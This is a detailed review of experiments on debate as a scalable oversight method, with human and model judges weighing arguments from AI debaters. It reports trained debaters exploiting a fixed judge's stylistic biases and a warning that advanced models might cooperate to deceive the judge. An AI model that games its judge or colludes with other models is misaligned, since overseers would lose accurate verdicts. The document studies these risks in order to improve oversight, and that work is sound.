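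With 20 questions, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the problem was partial checking rather than checking itself. The quote checker in the QuALITY debates avoids part of this problem because it tests every quotation, so the judge doesn't have to choose which ones to check.

### How results change as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what happens when models oversee much stronger ones. They treated debate as a game that the judge wins by picking the correct answer and the debaters win if the judge picks the wrong one. They gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater. As a rough measure of each model's general ability, they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, and compared the two Elo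 ratings with it.

On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges but had about the same ratings as debaters. The results were similar on QuALITY and a set of logic problems. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, neither rating changed much with capability. A model's debater rating covers the correct and incorrect sides together, so when it stays the same, more capable debaters are making judges neither more nor less accurate. This is less encouraging than Khan and colleagues' tournament, where accuracy rose with debater strength, though that study ranked debaters by persuasiveness instead of general ability.

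Engels and colleagues then used these trends to model a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. For a final model 400 points above the first, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success with debate. A gap of that size means the stronger model should win about 91% of direct comparisons. Their three other oversight games, including one about finding hidden malicious behavior in code, had success rates of only 9% to 14%.

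Debate's lead is misleading, however, because a judge who tosses a coin picks the correct answer 50% of the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games. The estimate for debate is less than 2 percentage points above chance. Adding intermediate models does not necessarily help, since every step has to succeed, and two steps that each work 70% of the time both succeed only 49% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the trends stay linear and that the debaters really oppose each other. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

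## Experiments with human judges

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI, so model judges are a stand-in for human ones. The first experiments with human judges on QuALITY stories found no benefit from debate. Later experiments found a benefit, but they differed from the first in several ways at once.

### Written arguments that did not help readers

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to defend correct and incorrect answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. The writers earned $0.10 when a judge picked a correct answer they had defended and $0.50 for an incorrect one, because false answers are harder to defend. The two sides did not respond to each other.

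The judges were 194 crowdworkers with 90 seconds for each question. They could open the whole story, so what they lacked was time. Some saw only the story, some also saw both sides' excerpts, and some saw the arguments as well. The table shows their accuracy, grouped by which of QuALITY's annotators had found the wrong answer tempting:

| What the judges saw | Tempting to hurried and careful readers | Tempting to hurried readers only | Tempting to careful readers only |
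|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Story and excerpts | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Story, excerpts and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

Excerpts improved accuracy in every group, but accuracy was 1.6 to 4.6 points lower when judges also saw the arguments. Lack of reading time probably wasn't the reason, since judges who saw the arguments typically finished in 57 seconds, and changing the time limit between 60 and 120 seconds had made almost no difference in pilots. Distrust may have contributed, since 21 of the 91 judges who answered a survey had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them. However, judges who said they read the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them.

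The team suspected that debate needs rebuttals, so in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they paid professional writers to rebut the existing arguments. One question was about an alien ship that had trapped a group of people. The writer arguing for a wrong answer claimed that the ship was taking them to bounty hunters. The writer of the rebuttal pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the ship explaining that its masters only wanted to question and examine the passengers.

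This time the researchers tested 32 judges, kept the best 16, and gave them up to five minutes with the story and other materials. Judges could also abstain. Under one payment scheme it paid to abstain when less than 60% sure, and under the other when less than 75% sure. These were their final judgments:

| Abstaining pays below | What the judges saw with the story | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
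|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Excerpts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% | Excerpts, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% | Excerpts | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% | Excerpts, arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments did not significantly change judges' accuracy under either scheme. Excluding abstentions, judges under the first scheme were right 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with them, and judges under the second were right 83% of the time either way. Poor writing does not obviously explain this, because two reviewers gave a sample of the arguments and rebuttals average scores above 7 out of 10.

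Both studies tested whether arguments help a reader who already has the story and the excerpts that the two sides selected. Those excerpts are also a product of the debate, and in the first study they did help. Similarly, Khan and colleagues' AI judge did better with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together.

### Live debates between people

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. From February to August 2023 they completed 413 debates and consultancies, some of them with GPT-4 as the debater or consultant.

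A judge began by stating a probability for each answer, and both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time. The judge and the debaters then took turns until the judge chose to stop. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The judge could ask questions, and received this score at the end:

judge's score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

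A judge who continues twice and ends with 90% on the correct answer scores −0.15 − 0.10, or −0.25. The same judge would score −3.42 with only 10% on the correct answer. A judge who stays at 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Confident mistakes therefore carry a severe penalty, and the small penalty for continuing discourages judges from having the debaters reveal the story piece by piece.

| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
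|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Judges were significantly more accurate with human debaters than with human consultants (p = 0.04), and needed fewer rounds. The debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Debate between people was the only format in which the average judge scored better than −1. In the other three formats, judges were right at least 74% of the time but lost more through confident mistakes and extra rounds than they gained.

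Judges were no more accurate with GPT-4's debates than with its consultancies, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Human consultants assigned the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 defended the correct answer (74%) than when it defended the wrong one (87%), perhaps because an honest consultant gives them no clear lie to catch. GPT-4 was also a weak debater. It presented about a third as much new quoted text per round as people did, and 35% of the text it quoted was repeated, compared with 3% for people.

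Michael and colleagues saw a trend in these results: replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Khan and colleagues later found the same pattern in their model tournament. But neither change in Michael and colleagues' results is statistically significant, and the 6-point rise in debate has a standard error of about 5 points. Michael's team also added consultancy in June and GPT-4 in July, when many of the human debates were already over, so the participants and how much practice they had differed between formats.

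### Human judges and AI debaters

Khan and colleagues began a larger test in December 2023. They trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, chosen for the quality of their explanations and their agreement with one another. Selecting them by accuracy would have required known answers, which would not be available in real oversight. GPT-4-Turbo served as the debaters and consultants, using the best of 16 arguments. The judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions, or about 20 per question across four formats.

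Judges read a finished transcript in two of the formats and could comment or ask questions after each round in the other two. Accuracy was 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy. Debate's lead was clear with finished transcripts (p = 0.001) but only just significant when judges could comment or ask questions (p = 0.048). In a separate test with 24 questions and 480 judgments, people who saw no transcript were right 60% of the time.

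In debate, judges were equally accurate with and without asking questions. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to steer debaters toward whatever the judges were unsure about. In a survey during the pilots, 13 of 16 judges said they relied mostly on quotes, so questions may be of little use if the debater still cannot find the right passage to quote.

Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident in debates, but their more confident verdicts were more often correct. In the finished debates, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were correct. The other verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time. Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident at the top of the scale, and were right in only 88% of the human debates where they were at least 95% sure. Khan and colleagues capped confidence at 95%, which may explain part of the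 difference.

Combining several people's verdicts, with up to six per question and weighted by confidence, raised accuracy with debate further, to between 95% and 98%. Repeated votes from a single AI judge had raised accuracy by only 4 points, probably because different people are less likely to make the same mistakes than repeated runs of one model. Khan and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain from combining people's verdicts came from cancelling out judges' mistakes and how much from cancelling out debaters' mistakes.

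### What could explain the change in results

| Study | Judge's access to the story | Exchange | Debaters | Debate compared with | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 90 seconds | One argument each | Freelance writers | Excerpts | None |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 5 minutes | Arguments and rebuttals | Freelance writers | Excerpts | None |
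| Michael and colleagues, people | None | Until the judge stops | Mostly trained debaters | Consultancy | 10 points |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | None | Until the judge stops | GPT-4 | Consultancy | None |
| Khan and colleagues | None | Three rounds | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | Consultancy | 10 points |

Khan and colleagues found a benefit from debate without human debaters or a judge who asks questions, so debate evidently needs neither. It may not need a better model than the one Michael and colleagues used, a long-context version of GPT-4. In the first of Khan and colleagues' pilot rounds, debate beat consultancy with that same model and no selection of arguments.

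Michael and colleagues' disappointing result with GPT-4 may therefore have come from their instructions to the model, which they admit they may not have refined enough. They also used only questions that required more than a sentence or two of context, which could have made their debates harder to judge. These possibilities make their comparison of GPT-4 with skilled people weaker evidence about debater strength than it first appears.

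Access to the story probably matters a great deal. Readers who could open it and had the excerpts were already right about three quarters of the time, while a judge who cannot see the story starts close to chance and has more to gain. The comparison matters too. Parrish and colleagues tested arguments against excerpts alone, a much harder baseline to beat than a consultant who is wrong half the time. Debates helped people who could not read the story in the later studies, but neither study gave people the quotes without the arguments, so the quotes could account for much of the benefit.

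The number of rounds may also have contributed. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the human debates judges got wrong, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other. None of the studies varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Khan and colleagues examined the transcripts and explanations behind all 161 wrong verdicts in their main experiment, about 60 of them in debates. A verdict could have several causes:

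| Cause | Share of wrong debate verdicts |
|---|---|
| Debater with the correct answer used evidence poorly | 67% |
| That debater did not respond adequately to the opponent | 26% |
| Quotes could not easily show that the answer was correct | 26% |
| Judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% |
| Correct answer required a large inference from the text | 14% |

Debaters often failed to quote a line in the story that would have settled the question. Other debaters repeated quotes when they needed new ones. In consultancy, 74% of wrong verdicts involved a judge who could not get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

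Michael and colleagues had found similar problems with human debaters. Poor use of evidence by the debater with the correct answer contributed to 46% of wrong debate verdicts, and failure to extract evidence contributed to 52% of wrong consultancy verdicts. These percentages are rough because the study had only about 25 wrong verdicts in each format.

Khan and colleagues concluded that the AI debaters limited the judges' accuracy. If better use of evidence had corrected all of that 67% of wrong verdicts, accuracy would have risen from 88% to about 96%. This is a best case, because a debater skilled enough to find the decisive quote would probably also be better at defending wrong answers.

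The error analysis covers only wrong verdicts, so it cannot show how large that second effect would be. Some correct verdicts may have depended on a weak performance by the debater with the wrong answer. These failures are harder to identify because a researcher can find an overlooked quote in the story but, as Michael and colleagues point out, has to invent an overlooked deception and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

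### A test with weaker debaters

Khan and colleagues' January 2024 round with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo is the most direct evidence on whether debater strength matters to human judges. It collected 519 judgments on 32 questions. These were the debaters, together with the one from the main experiment:

| Debater | Elo rating from AI judges | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | 141 | 47 |
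| Claude 2.1, best of 4 | 79 | 32 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 | −60 | 32 |

Human judges were less accurate when the debaters were Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo than when they were GPT-4-Turbo, as the ratings from the model tournament would predict. But the judges were about equally accurate with the two weaker models, although the ratings would predict a larger drop between those two. The ratings imply that GPT-4-Turbo would beat Claude 2.1 in 59% of debates and that Claude 2.1 would beat GPT-3.5-Turbo in 69%.

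Khan and colleagues infer that different things persuade people and AI judges. Debate accuracy alone cannot establish this, because it reflects how much more persuasive a model is when it argues for the correct answer than for the wrong one, not how persuasive it is overall. The consultancies are better evidence because a consultant's win rate measures persuasion directly. In the consultancies, too, the two weaker models had similar results, and both were less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo.

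Even the drop in accuracy has other possible explanations. The weaker debaters debated different questions, which may have been harder. They also used different base models, which may have been worse at reading comprehension, and Claude 2.1 picked from four drafts instead of 16. Practice is a less likely explanation, because the judges had more experience by January and should have improved.

A cleaner experiment would use one base model with different amounts of selection and give each version the same questions. Each version would need its own group of judges, since people remember the stories. Having people judge matches between different debaters would also produce human Elo ratings to compare with those from AI judges.

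### When the adviser is usually right

People can get good results simply by trusting an AI assistant that is usually right, which the consultants in these experiments were not. In a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than they did on their own, and better than the model did alone. The researchers suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped.

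Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalyzed the conversations and found a simpler possible explanation, that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended with the correct answer and 5.6 when they did not. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. Harder questions could also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern does not show that questioning the model made people less accurate. On QuALITY, where people could not know the answers beforehand, conversation length was not significantly related to accuracy.

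Deferring to a model can look like successful oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and defers on the rest to a model that is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. Together they get 79% right, 9 points more than the model alone. If the model were right 99% of the time, the person would add only 0.3 points. In both cases, the person catches none of the model's errors on questions they couldn't already answer.

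Recchia and colleagues then recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Everyone could talk with a language model, and half first read its arguments for both answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only talked with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often, while those who also read the opposing arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, reports that the opposing arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong. Oversight matters most in these cases, but the benefit was too small to produce a clear overall advantage.

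The opposing arguments were in effect a one-turn debate. The team did not test longer debates, but they knew of no published study in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten a leading model that chose its own answer and argued for it. Michael and colleagues' results show how hard it could be to beat such a model. Their judges were right 60% of the time with human consultants who defended the wrong answer, which implies about 88% with those who defended the correct one. If the consultants had been right 90% of the time and the judges had reacted in the same way, the judges' accuracy would have been about 85%, slightly above the 84% in debate but below the 90% they would have achieved by accepting every answer.

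Trust in the model can also distort how people check its work. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, 106 freelancers saw answers from a model they knew was usually but not always right, and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received research suggestions from the model. Final accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation. Michael and colleagues' judges had almost no opinion before the debates, so their results don't show how debate affects people who already favor an answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* set out to test this.

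## Judges who start with a belief

A judge who ends a debate with the right answer may have had it all along. Final accuracy depends on where the judges started and on how many answers changed in each direction:

final accuracy = starting accuracy + share of answers corrected − share of answers lost

If 70% of judges are right after a debate, the debate may have changed no answers. Or 50% may have been right beforehand, and the debate corrected 25% of all answers and turned 5% from right to wrong. Most earlier experiments compared judges who had seen a debate with separate, unaided judgments. If researchers instead question the same judge before and after the debate, they can count how many answers changed in each direction.

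### COVID-19 and climate claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The participants judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

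Each judge answered true or false and gave a confidence rating. Three rounds followed with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, who argued for a randomly assigned answer. The judge could ask questions, then answered again. The models could cite web sources that the judge could not open. These are the judges' accuracies over 448 sessions of each type:

| Judges | Debate: before, after | Consultancy: before, after |
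|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |

Judges' final accuracy was 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy (p < 0.01). The gap was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among skeptical ones, where it was not significant (p = 0.2). Debate helped both groups about equally, raising their accuracy by about 7 points, and the gaps differ because consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy. When the consultant was wrong, mainstream judges ended up agreeing with it 71% of the time, compared with 53% for skeptical judges. Perhaps people who distrust official accounts of the pandemic are also slower to trust a lone adviser, but the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

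Judges switched answers more often in consultancy (164 times) than in debate (117 times). Corrections made up 79 of the switches in consultancy, where gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and 74 of those in debate. Judges gave in to about 60% of the consultants who disagreed with them, including half of those arguing against a correct answer. Rahman and colleagues' suggestion that people often resist such consultants is inconsistent with these figures, which come from their own study.

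Judges were overconfident in both formats, though less so with debate. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Lower is better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25.

The mainstream judges started only 2 to 4 points ahead of the skeptical ones, so a judge's general view of the pandemic did little to predict whether they would get a particular claim right. The study therefore tests judges with strong views more than mistaken ones. The honest debaters may also have had better material, because the team found factual sources easily but often had to search unreliable sites for misinformation.

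The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of climate claims and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics, COVID-19 and climate. The lead was 10 points on COVID-19, so it was probably about 4 on climate. An earlier version tested climate claims only with model judges. It used 146 true claims and 37 false ones, so a judge who called every claim true would have scored 80%.

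### People and unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, uses topics that most people have only weak opinions about. Maria Victoria Carro and her team chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds. The experiments involved 507 people and eight judge models.

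For one topic, the team first asked people whether humans had developed supersonic aircraft, to identify who held the correct general belief. The debate was about a narrower question, whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely funded research and gave up. One debater cited the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976. The other had to maintain throughout that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. This requirement keeps the two positions distinct, but it also stops the dishonest debater from switching to a more defensible one.

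Three groups of people read debates and answered again on their own. Two of them then went on to a group discussion. The table shows their answers before any discussion, together with those of the consultancy group:

| Group | People | Before | After | Corrected | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, later discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
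| Debate, later discussion with models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The team's main result is the 16-point gain in the debate-only group (p = .028). That group started well below 50%, so it could have gained several points just by guessing again. The other two groups started near 50% and gained less, and neither gain was significant after the team corrected for multiple tests.

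Pooling the three debate groups gives a more reliable estimate. Accuracy among these 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, as 58 switched from a wrong answer to a right one and 25 did the reverse. An imbalance this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. So debate probably helped people, but by about 10 percentage points rather than 16.

Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. The debate-only group finished 9 points above the consultancy group, but with so few people the standard error of that difference is nearly 8 points. Consultancy raised people's confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate.

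After a debate, people were right about 60% of the time, compared with 88% for Khan and colleagues' human judges on QuALITY. Much of the difference may be because Khan's judges saw verified quotes, while Carro's had only the debaters' claims. Among people who began with the wrong general belief, accuracy in the debate-only group rose from 20% to 44%, which is still less than half.

Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the 1970s ban might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. The team takes this as a sign that the benefit carries over. The evidence is weak, because their accuracy was not significantly above chance and could plausibly have been anywhere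 from 13 points worse to 15 points better than with ordinary debate.

Both studies measured beliefs about the topic. Recchia and colleagues worry about a different belief, that the AI is probably right. Judges who trust a model and know or can guess its answer may lean toward that answer before the debate begins. Recchia and colleagues suggest reproducing this bias by showing judges the model's own answer first, which neither study did.

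### Models that already know the answers

Model judges started from a very different position. Without any special instructions, the five proprietary models answered 85% to 93% of the questions correctly before the debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. The last two columns show how many of their initial wrong answers debate corrected and how many right ones it spoiled:

| Judge | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
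|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, three debate groups | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

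Only GPT-5.2's change was statistically significant (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4's fall was not (p = .068).

Most of these models responded to the debates at least as well as people did. GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models corrected a larger share of their errors than people did, and all five models lost a smaller share of their right answers. They gained less overall because they started with few errors to correct and many right answers to lose. A judge that started at 85% accuracy and corrected errors and lost right answers at the same rates as people would gain about 5 points and lose about 14, ending at about 77%. Claude Sonnet 4 ended slightly above that.

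This comparison is a little unfair to people because many of their right answers were lucky guesses, which are easier to abandon than facts they know. Still, the raw change in accuracy cannot show that people judge debates better than these models.

The evidence against the three small open models is stronger. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% (p < .01), Llama-3.1-8B from 74.4% to 62.8% and Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, although the last two declines were not significant. These models tended to favor whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83% of the time when the correct side went first and 42% when it went second. A judge with this bias needs to be fixed or replaced before we can learn much about debate from its verdicts.

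### Planting a belief in a model

The team assigned beliefs to the models so that the models' starting accuracy would be low enough to improve. In the main version, the team instructed each judge to adopt either the true or the false general belief, and to revise it only if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Half the judges received each belief, which lowered the proprietary models' average starting accuracy to around 50%, close to that of people.

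Two of the five then improved in a similar way to people. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% (p < .001) and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9% (p = .022). The other three changed by less than 2 points. Among the open models, Qwen fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, and the other two did not change significantly.

These models probably did not believe what the team had planted. GPT-5.2 answered 85% of the questions correctly without the instruction but only 17% when told to hold the false belief, so it evidently still had the knowledge and was playing a role. After the debate, its accuracy in that role fell to 6%. The debate may have misled it, or the transcript may have made it clearer which answer suited the role. The instruction also made the models follow their beliefs more closely than people followed theirs. Before the debate, 87% of the models' answers matched the planted belief, while 67% of people's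 answers matched their own general belief.

The team also tried a method without instructions, which keeps part of a small model's internal activity close to a pattern extracted from a character, such as a physicist or someone afraid of flying. On its own, this barely made Llama or Qwen adopt the false belief, and it damaged Gemma's knowledge of the right answers. No method yet produces a model that is sincerely mistaken the way a person can be.

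### Group verdicts

The theory of juries predicts that voting helps when judges are usually right and make different mistakes. After the experiment, the team tested this by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. Majority verdicts were correct 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after. When more confident people's votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant (p = .028).

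The 65.3% accuracy was the highest of any human condition, but it amounts to only two more correct groups out of 72 than simple voting. Simple voting did about as well as theory predicts, since three judges who are each right 58.6% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would reach a correct majority 63% of the time.

Talking did not further improve people's accuracy. In one condition, two to four people discussed the debate in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person talked with two models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not significant. People became more confident in their answers in both conditions.

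No voting method significantly improved the accuracy of model judges, but the experiment's design made improvement difficult. The judges in the voting groups were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the proprietary model that benefited least from debate. In half the groups, the researchers had given most of the judges the false belief. A vote in such a group is wrong unless the debate changes some judges' beliefs, which rarely happened with this model.

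Requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022). But the team scored groups that failed to agree as wrong, and these made up 4.1% of the total, so this scoring rule could account for most of the drop.

Discussion helped more in mixed groups, where the judges were drawn from five different models and each had a demographic profile. In mixed groups of seven, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion (p = .006). It had fallen 3 points while the judges read the debate, so the net gain was only 3 points. In groups of identical models, judges who held a correct minority view tended to give it up more often than those who held an incorrect one. In mixed groups, judges with an incorrect minority view tended to give it up more often. This favors diverse juries, though the experiment cannot separate the effect of using different models from that of the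 profiles.

### Model judges as stand-ins for people

Researchers often use model judges because testing people is slow and expensive. Rahman and colleagues examined how closely the two match by having models judge the COVID-19 claims. Some copies of GPT-4o received a persona based on a real participant's age, politics, education and views about the pandemic. These were the accuracies with debate:

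| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters knew | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters did not know | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |

Debate beat consultancy with every type of judge, so a researcher who had tested only model judges would have correctly concluded that debate was better. Plain GPT-4o also matched the human judges' average accuracy almost exactly.

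GPT-4o did not match the human judges' individual verdicts nearly as well. It agreed with the human judge in 67.9% of debates. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree in 58% even if their mistakes were unrelated. In debate, personas made GPT-4o more accurate than the people it was imitating, but agreement fell to 66.1%. In consultancy, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%, so they may capture something of how a person reacts to a single adviser. If the aim is to find arguments that would fool people, a judge with the same average accuracy but different mistakes will miss many of them.

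Confidence was a better sign of accuracy in people than in misled models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in that analysis. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with a planted false belief were less confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Giving confident votes more weight could therefore help a human jury but harm a jury of misled models.

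The result can also depend on which model is the judge. On the same debates, without planted beliefs, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of almost 6 points for GPT-5.2 to a loss of 25 points for Gemma. A researcher who used one model in place of people could have concluded that debate works, does nothing or does serious harm. Model judges are still useful for comparing many formats cheaply if researchers report starting accuracy and how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, then repeat the most important comparisons with people.

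## Training debaters to win on hidden texts

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so unlike best-of-N sampling, it can produce arguments that the model would hardly ever have written before. Two groups have trained debaters on the QuALITY stories and measured judge accuracy. A team at Anthropic found that accuracy rose, mainly because the team also trained the judge. The NYU group kept the judge fixed and found a small gain.

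### Anthropic's run with Claude 2

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) presented early results from an experiment led by Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic. The debaters and the judge began as fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's, because in earlier attempts at Anthropic the models had failed to engage with each other over several rounds. The team used 1,586 questions for training and 500 others for testing.

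After reading both arguments, the judge produces a logit for each answer, which is a raw score that the model converts into a probability. The gap between the two logits set the reward:

reward for debater A = judge's logit for A − judge's logit for B

Debater A's reward was the natural logarithm of the ratio of the judge's probability for A to its probability for B. Debater B received the same number with the opposite sign. If the judge favors A by 80% to 20%, A's reward is about 1.39 and B's is −1.39. At 99% to 1%, the rewards are 4.60 and −4.60. The formula does not include the correct answer, so an argument for a wrong answer receives the same reward as an equally convincing argument for the right one.

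At first the team added a reward from a preference model. This model scored the general quality of a single argument, given its instructions, as in ordinary RLHF, unlike the preference models used for best-of-N sampling. Both debaters could score well at once, so the reward could in principle have kept their writing sensible while they competed for the judge's verdict. Further experiments showed that it was unnecessary, because training on the verdict alone gave similar results.

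The debaters' Elo ratings rose with training, and best-of-N sampling raised them further. Bowman's slides report an improvement of 100 points, which predicts a 64% win rate against the original debater. Radhakrishnan read roughly 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written each one, and thought the debaters were learning to find the best evidence for their side.

One debate by the strongest version shows a weakness of the single-argument format. In the story, Dan takes the alien Blote, who wants a time machine, to a prison. The debater arguing for the wrong answer claimed they went to a time machine factory. It quoted Dan finding "Time, Incorporated" in a directory and Blote admiring what he takes to be an assembly area, and the quote checker verified both passages. The debater arguing for the correct answer quoted a passage about a barred door, but the checker marked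 it unverified, which can happen after a small copying error. Each debater made only one argument, so the second debater could not correct the quotation or explain Blote's mistake.

### Training the judge alongside the debaters

In the first experiments the judge stayed fixed, and the debaters learned to exploit its stylistic biases. A debater with a wrong answer would first say that the other answer might look correct at first glance, then that a closer look favored its own. This trick stopped being a problem after the team began training the judge alongside the debaters, using the correct answers to some of the questions.

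To measure the judge's progress, the team had three versions of it read debates by every version of the debaters, always with two equally strong debaters. They also trained a judge that saw the same questions without any arguments:

| Judge's training steps | Accuracy with debates | Accuracy without arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The judge without arguments could only memorize answers to the training questions, which did not help it answer new ones. The judge with arguments increased its lead from 5.9 to 10.7 points, so it had probably learned to evaluate arguments better.

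The rise from 73.1% to 77.7% reflects a change in the judge, since each figure is an average over the same mix of weaker and stronger debaters. Within each version of the judge, the team found no strong relationship between accuracy and the debaters' ratings. Radhakrishnan thought the models' limited abilities were a more likely reason for this than a flaw in debate. Bowman was right to tell his audience that the overall system was getting better at producing true answers even as the dishonest debater became more effective, but the improvement came mostly from training the judge.

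Differences in strength between debaters mattered far more. Accuracy fell considerably when the debater with the wrong answer had the higher rating, though the judge with 50 steps of training did better than the earlier versions. This is why Irving and colleagues had assumed debaters of about equal strength. In self-play, the debaters are equally strong on average, but one copy can still have a much easier case to argue.

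Training the judge also requires correct answers, which people won't have for the questions where they most need debate. The team planned to train the judge on many tasks with known answers, then freeze it while the debaters trained on a new task. Bowman called it a big open question whether the judge's skill would carry over to the new task, and an experiment with one task could not answer it.

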